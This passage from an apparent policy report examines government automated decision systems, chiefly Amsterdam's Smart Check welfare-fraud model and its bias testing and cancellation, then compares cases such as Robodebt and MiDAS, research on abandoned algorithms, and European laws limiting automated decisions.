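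Even reading every contract's value correctly would not have shown how much money the VA could save. The 585 contracts the VA cancelled in March were worth $1.8 billion, but it had already spent about half of that. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security claimed it might avoid $10.5 billion in costs, based on the most it could have spent, and had so far taken back about $92 million.

A capable model might flag some of these problems. For example, the instructions were to cancel contracts for "healthcare technology management", which includes looking after medical equipment, but also to keep contracts for maintaining critical medical equipment. Flagging that conflict would help only if someone with authority at the VA then decided which instruction to follow. If the model guessed instead, even sensibly, it would be setting the department's policy on which services to keep.

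The same test helps in weighing the experts' criticism, or any other reason for keeping a decision from AI. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracts at the US Treasury under President Obama, told ProPublica that AI was "absolutely the wrong tool for this" because its convincing answers are often wrong. That objection weakens as models improve. Coglianese complained that the instructions seemed to assume contracts were almost inherently wasteful, an objection that applies however good the model is.

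DOGE's corrections made that bias worse. Lavingia thought one set came from a colleague who had found an earlier version not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that the only corrections based on past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Nobody seems to have added one for a contract it had flagged wrongly, such as the one for ceiling lifts. A stronger model with the same corrections would also have flagged too many contracts.

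## Amsterdam's Smart Check, tested and dropped

In 2023 Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a risk scoring model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, could not rule out that it discriminated, and abandoned it that November.

Outsiders know an unusual amount about the project. In January 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents, and the city handed them over at once. Lighthouse later worked with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* on an article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants'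 records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them and returned the totals. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### Fewer investigations, more errors found

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes doubtful ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and payment may be delayed in the meantime. In more than half of these cases, they find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

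The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of the cases it did investigate. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. It had the national childcare benefits scandal in mind, and had dropped an older scorecard that used applicants' gender, education, neighbourhood and parenthood.

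### How the model worked

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that essentially adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Staff could therefore see, for example, how much someone's assets had raised their score. It used 15 features, including previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity.

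*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, describes what happened to an application in the pilot. The threshold in step 2 comes from Lighthouse Reports.

1. The model gave the application a score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score was above 0.56, the application went to the enforcement department.
3. An enforcement officer checked whether it really deserved an investigation.
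4. If so, another officer investigated and gave advice.
5. An official from the income department made the decision. That department could also refer applications the model had not flagged.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A model trained on such cases will overestimate how many applications need investigating. Suppose that 7% of applications contain errors, compared with 50% in the training data, and that the same features point to errors in both groups. An application with a score of 0.56 would then have about a 9% chance of containing an error.

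### The first test

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To measure bias, the city compared the share of each group that the model had wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Other measures can give a different picture, as Lighthouse's figures for the first model show.

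| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that investigators had found something to investigate in about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the others. When these rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot be equal on every measure. Bias may partly explain the difference in rates, if investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants.

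By May 2022 the city knew that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the features had not prevented this disparity. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. They too were biased, but in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

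### Reweighting the past

The team knew the project would be cancelled if it could not correct the bias. The team tried reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. In an invented example, the training data show that investigators found errors in 40 of 100 Western applicants' cases and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants' cases.

| Past cases | Number | Weight of each | Weighted total |
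|---|---|---|---|
| Western, error found | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no error | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, error found | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no error | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After reweighting, errors look equally common in both groups. The model still does not use nationality as an input, but it is less likely to raise the score for features more common among non-Western applicants.

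After the correction, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants in the test data at almost the same rate, and internal testing showed it to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened after the correction. The gap in the last row of the earlier table also grew substantially. That is to be expected, because a model that flags fewer non-Dutch people will tend to still flag the clearest cases among them.

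Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also pointed out that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such biases are harder to detect because each finer division leaves fewer people to compare.

### The live pilot

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse's results cover June to August. This time, applicants the model flagged could face a real investigation.

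The bias returned, but against different people. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for. The model's biases on sex and nationality resembled those the city had found in its caseworkers.

Smart Check also led to more investigations, not fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the bias. Nobody has established why the bias changed direction.

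The city's summary, on its research site openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to the summary, the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better" than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. The journalists' account is more credible because it is based on totals from the pilot, whereas the summary gives no figures.

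Neither account provides a reliable comparison between the model and caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a pilot in which a person would review each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The city could have had the model and caseworkers select cases independently, then sent the cases to investigators without telling them how each had been selected.

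The sample was also small for detecting bias. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women than men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. If the model had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the ratio would be the same, but chance would rarely produce such a gap. So the model may have looked biased without the city being able to prove it, and the city certainly could not prove that the model was fair.

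### Who approved and who objected

The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights and trained staff not to rely on it too much. It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan for Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that represented welfare recipients and included some. They met the council twice more. In March 2022, two months before the city found the bias, the council advised the city to stop. It considered variables such as year of birth discriminatory and objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

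That percentage is not enough to judge whether the model was worthwhile, because Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. But the model would process every applicant's data, including that of the large majority who had done nothing wrong.

The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported it, because there was "too much emotion" among its members about the benefits system. The council could influence the list of features but could not block the model.

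The elected city council had little say either. It learned of the project in March 2023, when the pilot was about to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

### A condition for stopping

Before the pilot began, the city promised to decide afterwards whether the new method was better for its residents. It also said it would continue only if it could prevent unintended discrimination. De Koning described the approach as seeing "if it was going to work", rather than insisting that it must.

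In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs on the city's executive, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot, because the city could not be certain that it had met the condition on discrimination. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council agreed with him on 17 April 2024, after an evaluation and a technical briefing.

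The condition put the burden of proof on the project. An inconclusive test counted as a failure, so Groot Wassink could drop the model without proof that it had harmed anyone. In Robodebt, the burden fell on the recipients.

The condition was still vague. The accounts of it give no maximum difference between groups and no minimum number of applications. No model or caseworker could meet a literal demand for certainty. A more precise condition would have named the groups to compare, the measure of bias, the largest acceptable gap and the person who would decide. It would also have made it harder for the team to ask for another year, or for an alderman who liked the results to overlook a bias.

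### Did the testing work, or come too late?

On a favourable reading, the city did what a government should do when it tries something risky. It tested the model on past applications, corrected a serious bias, piloted it on a limited number of live applications and stopped when it performed badly. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the projected savings had been real, the model would have paid for itself in under three months, so the city had a reason to try it.

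Testing also showed that caseworkers were biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy about dropping it because that meant going back to those caseworkers. "It's a bit like no decision," he said. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials.

Critics reply that the Participation Council had reached the right conclusion in March 2022 without any of this. Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, said the council had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate. The council had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the endless demands for documents and the distrust they felt from officials. IJmker wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to contact people personally. De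 Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

The pilot could not have resolved all of the Participation Council's objections. An accurate and unbiased model would have greatly weakened the objection about discrimination, but the council could still have asked why the city needed to score every applicant and who had agreed to it. Those questions needed a political decision, and the city could have put them to its elected council in 2022 at almost no cost. The elected council could then have given the pilot a mandate or stopped it before the model wrongly flagged applicants.

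The city could have discovered its caseworkers' bias without a model by having experts recheck a sample of their decisions. The critics are therefore right about the order of events, though the pilot was worth more than its failure suggests. It is much less clear that the city should have treated the recipients' objection as a veto. The existing process was also harming people, and a better method of selection might have helped the people the council represented.

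The city's handling of its findings weakens the favourable reading. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. A 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, lists existing safeguards, such as having a second person check every decision on an application. These do not directly address whom caseworkers send for investigation. The draft mentions Smart Check only in a note about possibly adding a reference to the analysis.

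The city also abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. According to the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. The notice does not mention Smart Check.

### What made it possible to stop

The condition helped largely because the city had collected the data to test it. Officials knew applicants' sex and nationality, although the model did not use them, and a person checked the applications it flagged, so the city could see which groups the model had wrongly selected. Robodebt's officials had dropped most enquiries and had no comparable evidence about the debts they raised.

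Stopping was also easy. The city had developed the model mostly with its own staff, so it had no large contract to break, and caseworkers could go back to selecting cases themselves. Groot Wassink did not manage the project day to day, so he could cancel it without having to defend his own work. He also had reasons to fear continuing, since a national scandal was still recent and journalists were already examining the code. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes the cancellation partly to mounting political pressure.

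Above all, the model had not reduced investigations and was not noticeably better at finding errors, so Groot Wassink gave up little by ending it. The city's promise would have been much harder to keep if the model had saved €2.4 million a year while wrongly flagging more women than men.

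## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the agencies in the seven cases, only Amsterdam is known to have decided in advance what condition would make it stop and to have collected the data to check that condition. The table has eight rows because the case on Australia after Robodebt covers two systems. "None known" means that no public source mentions a stopping condition, though one may have existed.

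| System | Who proposed it | Stated problem | Alternatives on record | Legal check | Test | Who had to prove what | Who could stop it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Compliance staff at Human Services | Backlog, then savings and fraud | Software flags cases, officials check them | Objection in 2014 never reached Cabinet | Pilot with no known stopping point | Recipient had to disprove the debt | Ministers | Solicitor-General's advice |
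| Dutch risk model | Tax administration's managers | Fraud and pointless checks | Older checks on a single criterion | Managers adopted a privacy assessment after use had ended | One long weekend | Parent had to document the claim | Benefits office managers | Shortage of handlers, then privacy law |
| Michigan's MiDAS | The agency, with a consultancy | Old mainframe, too few staff | Software recommends, examiner reviews | None known before launch | None known | Claimant had to rebut a finding of fraud | Agency's director | Director's order after staff warnings |
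| England's grades | Education officials | Grades without exams or inflation | Exams on time or later, leaving certificate | Minister's direction under existing law | Rerun of 2019 with real exam marks | Pupil had to find a mistake in data or process | Education secretary or Ofqual | Public outcry |
| Jobseeker penalties | Employment department | Not on record | None known | Nobody checked the software when the law changed | Against the department's own rules | Jobseeker needed a reasonable excuse | Department's secretary | Legal advice |
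| Aged care levels | Government, in a budget | Unequal assessments | An override, in an early trial | Late exchanges, largely blacked out | Questions and data, but not the final algorithm | Older person had to request a review | Ministers or parliament | Still in use |
| Veterans' contracts | Unclear | 30-day deadline | None known | None known | None known | Unclear | Department's secretary | Unknown |
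| Smart Check | City welfare officials | Needless investigations, debts | Caseworkers' own selection | Privacy and human rights assessments | Nearly 1,600 live applications | City had to rule out discrimination | City alderman | Failed its condition |

Most of the gaps are in the row on veterans' contracts. There was no formal inquiry into that tool, so the gaps may reflect a lack of evidence more than what officials did.

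### Backlogs and savings

In Robodebt, Michigan and the veterans' department, officials had more cases than their staff could handle and concluded that software should take over. But a backlog is not evidence that the agency's records contain the information needed to decide those cases, or that every case is worth pursuing.

Sound decisions often depended on slow steps, such as asking an employer for fortnightly pay figures, reaching a claimant, or finding out what a hospital used a contract for. The software was fast largely because it skipped these steps. Estimates of savings can hide this problem because they also count money collected on false debts.

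Workload does not explain every decision to automate. The jobseeker system cancelled few enough payments for officials to consider each one. England had examiners, but there were no exams for them to mark. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, and the Australian government wanted consistent care assessments.

The tool on offer may also influence what people see as the problem. *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, by Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, describes an analysis of the websites of companies selling AI for the care of older people. The websites portrayed carers and the people they look after as lacking exactly what the companies' products supplied. Something similar may have happened in Michigan, where a consultancy helping to buy software treated the staff's reluctance to find fraud as a fault to correct.

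### Legal questions, narrow or late

Human Services sought legal advice on Robodebt three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether income averaging was lawful, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Officials who ask such a narrow question can get a reassuring answer and then treat it as clearance for the whole scheme. In Michigan, the federal labour department objected to automatic fraud findings almost two years after they began. In the jobseeker case, lawyers and policy staff each assumed the other had understood the problem.

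Good legal advice, given early and passed on, would probably have changed all three systems. It would have done much less in the English, Dutch and aged care cases, where the law itself gave people less protection. In England, the education secretary had the power to issue his direction, and the model largely followed it. The Dutch courts had long accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule. In aged care, the government wrote the rules that, on the department's reading, left no room for an override.

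### Reviews that took automation for granted

Several reviews did not examine the decision to automate. The actuaries who examined the aged care trial were not asked whether the algorithm could replace a human decision-maker. Britain's statistics regulator declined to judge the policy of calculating grades. The Australian employment department compared its software with its own business rules. Human Services used Robodebt's 2017 pause to improve the letters.

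A narrow review can be useful. An actuary can judge whether a dataset is good enough without deciding who should control older people's care. But officials misuse a review when they cite it as approval of something the reviewer never considered.

Two cases are exceptions. English officials compared six ways of replacing the summer's exams, although the main options shown to ministers did not include all six. In Amsterdam, the council of welfare recipients asked whether the city should score applicants at all, but the city went ahead anyway.

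### Warnings and the power to act

David Mason in Canberra, Stephen Geskey in Michigan and the recipients' council in Amsterdam each objected to a system they could not stop. Even Jason Ryman, who led the early work on Robodebt, shared another official's reservations but felt under time pressure to advance the proposal, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

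The people with the authority to refuse often knew less than those without it. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Scott Morrison's failure to realise that the advice he received was misleading.

Warning someone with the power to stop a system does not always stop it. Australia's prime minister knew of the objection to Robodebt's averaging almost three years before the scheme ended, and England's education secretary heard about the model's main weakness a month before the results. In Michigan, however, the director turned off the automatic findings after her staff warned her. By the time each of the three was warned, stopping meant admitting that earlier decisions might be wrong.

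Putting the burden of proof on the people affected made it easier for agencies to continue. The brief that Morrison signed described Robodebt as giving people an opportunity "to provide evidence to correct the calculation", as quoted in James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*. An agency that sees this burden as an opportunity for people to respond can take their silence to mean that the calculation was right. Amsterdam put the burden of proof on its own project, although applicants flagged by the model still faced an investigation.

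### Sixty-one cancelled systems

A larger set of cases can show whether these patterns are unusual. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They asked experts in each place for examples and searched news and government documents. They then studied 12 systems in detail and interviewed 23 people.

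They recorded every reason they found for each cancellation, so the numbers add up to far more than 61.

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
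| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Governments cancelled the 61 systems for an average of about 2.4 reasons each. This fits the seven cases, where systems seldom ended for a single reason. Of the 61 systems, 31 were already in use when governments cancelled them, and 18 of those cancellations resulted from a government review or legal challenge.

The leading reason, ineffectiveness, is hard to interpret. A system may be ineffective because its builders made mistakes, or because no system could do the task with the records available. Officials may also find it easier to say that the software did not work than to say they should never have bought it.

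The sample is also an odd one for judging welfare decisions, because policing and law account for 32 of the systems and benefits for only 12. Eighteen of the cancellations were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, and nine of the 19 legal actions were bans passed by city councils. Robodebt and MiDAS are among the 12 detailed studies, so the research cannot independently confirm what those two cases suggest.

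### Why agencies abandon algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms run by governments and companies. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, mostly by choice, and were still using the other 16. When a court or the executive had to force the decision to abandon a system, it took much longer, often years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement over home care budgets.

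Visibility helped bring these systems to an end. Oregon halted its child welfare algorithm two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Visibility may also help explain why England's grading model lasted four days and Robodebt lasted four years. Pupils all received their results on the same morning and could compare them, while debt letters reached people separately.

This research is more useful than a list of cancellations because it includes systems that survived, but all 40 systems had attracted a campaign. The researchers relied on public sources and suspected that some owners had financial reasons they never disclosed.

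Chappidi and Singh (2026) show in *To Build or Not to Build?* that findings about abandoned systems depend heavily on where researchers look. They first searched AIAAIC, a public database of incidents and controversies involving algorithms, and found 91 abandoned systems among 2,109 entries. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the abandonments, and 85% of the 91 systems had already been in use.

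They then asked people who work on AI systems about projects their organisations had abandoned, or should have. Of the 17 projects described, only three involved ethical concerns, while 14 involved development problems such as missing data or poor performance. Many ended before anyone used them.

The survey was small and covered businesses as well as government, but the same researchers used the same categories and got nearly opposite results. A scandal database contains systems that upset the public, while practitioners remember projects that wasted their time.

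### What failures can and cannot show

Like the database, the seven cases leave out automated systems that caused no harm. If most scandals began with a backlog, we can conclude little from that without knowing how many harmless systems also began with one.

| | All systems | Scandals | Share that caused a scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began with a backlog | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Did not | 200 | 4 | 2% |
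| Had no proper legal check | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Had one | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |

An inquiry into the 20 scandals would find a backlog in 16 and a missing legal check in 16. The two would look equally important, although in this example only the missing check makes a scandal more likely.

Nobody has the data to fill the first column for real governments. OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* says that most government AI work is still exploratory or in pilots, with limited documentation. Researchers also contribute to the gap, since critical scholars have often left the question of what might work to others, such as the developers, as Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala point out.

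Inquiries can establish how a particular harm came about. Dividing a casual worker's annual pay by 26 gives the wrong figure for many fortnights, even if many other automated systems work well. An unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of fraud, and this is clear without a control group. The seven cases are therefore much better evidence of how automation can cause harm than of how often it does, or of whether people would have done better.

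### An unlawful rule in human hands

People can also apply an unlawful rule on a very large scale. *Lessons in lawfulness*, by Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson (2023), found that Australia's welfare agency had unlawfully apportioned people's wages when they did not fit its fortnightly periods. It did this from at least 2003 until the law changed in December 2020.

Income apportionment spreads the pay on one payslip evenly over the days the payslip covers, even if those days fall in two benefit fortnights. In Anderson's example, a casual worker's payslip shows A$1,400 for 14 days, seven of them in each fortnight.

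| | First fortnight | Second fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| Actually earned | A$1,120 | A$280 |
| Counted under apportionment | A$700 | A$700 |

The agency may therefore pay too much benefit in the first fortnight and too little in the second. Under the simplified benefit rule in the earlier Robodebt example, the two errors would cancel out, because every dollar the worker earns above A$100 in either fortnight reduces her benefit by 50 cents. They would not cancel out if her earnings in one fortnight were below A$100, or high enough to reduce her benefit to zero.

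Robodebt's averaging distorted people's incomes more than apportionment did, because it spread income over a whole year and was often done without payslips. The median debt potentially affected by apportionment was A$330, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*.

The number of people involved was nevertheless large. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution of Income Apportionment* (2025) dates the practice to the early 1990s and estimates that it may have affected 5.5 million debts, held by about three million people and worth A$4.4 billion. If it affected all those debts, it reached roughly 100,000 people a year. Robodebt reached more than 500,000 people in about four years, or at least 125,000 a year.

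Anderson attributed the error to decision-makers who applied a section of the Social Security Act incorrectly, and was satisfied that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood it. The finding does not describe what part computers played in the calculations, so the case is not a clean comparison between people and machines. The case does show that an unlawful method can affect a vast number of people for decades without a scheme like Robodebt, and that the officials involved may not notice.

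Correcting the mistake was slow too. The agencies learned of the problem in October 2020. *Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023) reports that almost three years later about 108,000 reviews and potential debts were waiting, and the agency could not tell which decisions were affected without opening each file. By contrast, the employment department could count the 964 payments that its software had unlawfully cancelled. Software can make errors easier to trace, but Michigan's changing counts show that it does not always do so.

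The government treated the two errors differently. It reduced to zero the debts that Robodebt raised through averaging, but in 2025 it passed a law that retrospectively validated the apportioned debts, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026). People can apply for up to A$600 per eligible debt, as the Department of Social Services' *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision* explains.

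### A tool that helped

One of the best-evaluated successes is a risk score for child protection, where other governments have dropped similar tools. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of the score in a US county where social workers must decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

Teams of about five people discussed each report. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 that used past child welfare records to predict whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Using the score was voluntary, and workers consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

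In the group with the score, 21% fewer children later went to hospital with injuries, although the overall rate of investigations did not change. Differences in harm between racial, ethnic and income groups also appeared to shrink by half, but the trial was too small to be sure. Only 4% of the children were Black, so the results for them are particularly uncertain.

The workers did not simply investigate the cases with the highest scores, and they had information that the model lacked, such as the details of the current allegation. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them some of the work of searching a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

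The trial measured success with hospital records, which the child protection agency did not produce. This was a much better test than the one used by the builders of the Dutch model, who relied on the office's own experts.

The county also had a backlog, because it had too few staff to visit every family. Its tool scored risk and was trained on officials' past decisions. None of these features by itself, then, distinguishes bad automation from good.

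The tool left the decision to people, so its success does not show that full automation works. The best evidence on full automation comes from Sweden, where 13 agencies made 148 million decisions in 2019 and fully automated 121 million of them without using AI. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) examined parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits in detail. It found that people got decisions faster without higher administrative costs, and that treatment had become somewhat more equal.

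In Sweden, auditors could attribute lower costs to automation only for parental benefit. They criticised the agencies for doing far too little to check whether automated decisions were correct. The Swedish case is good evidence that full automation can be fast and routine, but weaker evidence that its decisions are correct.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether automation caused the harm, researchers would need to compare automation with what the agency would otherwise have done. For a system like Robodebt, they could randomly assign similar cases to four groups: officials working as before, officials using software to choose whom to contact, software deciding alone, and officials applying a simpler rule. Independent experts would check the results without knowing which group each case came from. The comparison would have to include people who never appeal, and measure the effort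 it takes them to find old payslips.

None of the seven cases has a comparison that assigned similar individual cases to different methods. The Dutch study of handlers' files, Michigan's reversal rates and Amsterdam's pilot come closest.

*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* compares ways of choosing who should receive emergency cash in Togo in 2020. The programme had enough money for 29% of people in the poorest areas. A model using phone data wrongly excluded 53% of the poorest people, compared with 59% to 78% under the other methods open to the government. The model was better than every other feasible method, though a 53% error rate on its own would look disastrous in an inquiry. The comparison does not settle whether people should have to accept a computer's judgement of their poverty.

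Testing full automation is harder, because the law may forbid it. Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so they had to estimate how it would have done. They estimated that workers who saw the algorithm's score would probably have done better. An agency can also run software without showing officials its output while they decide, which at least shows where the two disagree.

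None of these designs covers the earlier choice of whether to automate. To study it, researchers would need to follow proposals from the first memo onward, including those that a lawyer, minister or budget office rejected.

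## Laws on when a decision may be automated

An agency seldom has to convince anyone outside it that a decision should be automated. Most laws on automated decisions regulate how the agency automates, for example by requiring it to inform people or let them complain to an official afterwards. A few prohibit automating some decisions or require the state to justify its choice to automate. This section compares these laws as if each had applied to Robodebt and the other six cases, regardless of country.

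### Germany's limit on discretion

Under section 35a, which was added to Germany's Administrative Procedure Act in 2017, an authority may fully automate an individual decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Officials have a margin of assessment if the courts largely leave them to judge whether the facts meet a standard, as when they mark an exam.

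The permission can be a single sentence, such as the one in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* that allows regional public broadcasters to issue fee notices automatically. Nobody has to show that automation is better than hiring staff or simplifying the rules, but the agency does need a lawmaker's agreement.

This rule would have stopped England's calculated grades, and Australia's automatic cancellation of jobseekers' payments after officials gained discretion over them. It would also have stopped Michigan's automatic fraud findings, which no state law permitted. But it would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because Australian law already let computers make social security decisions, and what someone earned in a fortnight is a question of fact, not discretion. It would not have stopped the Dutch risk model or Smart Check, because officials made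 the final decisions. Nor would it have stopped the aged care tool, because the government had written rules that left no discretion.

The German social code has a looser rule, which lets welfare offices fully automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case individually. Some legal scholars would take a similar approach to discretion in general, letting machines exercise it unless a case might have special circumstances. But a person or system first has to detect those circumstances, and in the aged care example no question captured how fast Bill's health was declining.

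### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lists these exceptions from the former British version of the article.

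The second exception matters most for governments because they can propose the authorising law themselves. The law must include safeguards, but governments don't have to compare automation with other options. Article 22 would have prohibited Michigan's fully automated findings, which no such law authorised. Robodebt might have qualified for the exception if Australia had added safeguards, such as a right to have an official review the case.

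The word "solely" also gives organisations an incentive to add a person who approves whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

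The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it. The court did not specify how often a lender must follow the score to meet this test. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would still have applied if a Michigan examiner had merely followed the software's logic.

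### Do selection tools need their own law?

Dutch government agencies often use software to choose whom officials check, and the ruling raised the question of whether this use requires a specific law. When the GDPR took effect, Dutch lawmakers assumed that such tools did not always amount to profiling or automated decisions, and so did not always need one. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the childcare benefits scandal and an early opinion in the SCHUFA case cast doubt on that assumption.

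In 2024 the state's lawyers advised the finance ministry that automated risk selection could well count as automated decision-making. The Dutch Data Protection Authority was more permissive that October. In its view, agencies need no specific law if selection has no consequences for people until an official has meaningfully intervened. Agencies must also investigate the risk of discrimination, check for it again periodically, prevent other significant effects and make the selection sufficiently known to the people concerned.

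The childcare model would have failed this test because the benefits office withheld payment when the model selected an award, before a handler had opened the file, and later used the scores for other purposes. Smart Check would have come closer to passing, because an officer first checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation. But the authority's conditions cover only how agencies use selection tools and do not require an agency to explain why it wants one.

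Some evidence on whether agencies comply comes from Drouen and colleagues, who sent a questionnaire to 86 public bodies and held group interviews with 11. Based on what those 11 said, the ban in Article 22 did not seem to apply to their tools, but the researchers did not examine the tools themselves. Some of the bodies were still working out which tools they had.

All 11 public bodies checked their tools periodically, although some checked only that the software worked. They generally had not explicitly considered discrimination when developing and managing the tools. Many also thought that selecting someone did not affect how an official then treated the file. Only 42% of the bodies surveyed completed the full questionnaire, so the results are a rough guide. The researchers advised managers to decide whether their organisation should use such tools at all.

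### The SyRI judgment

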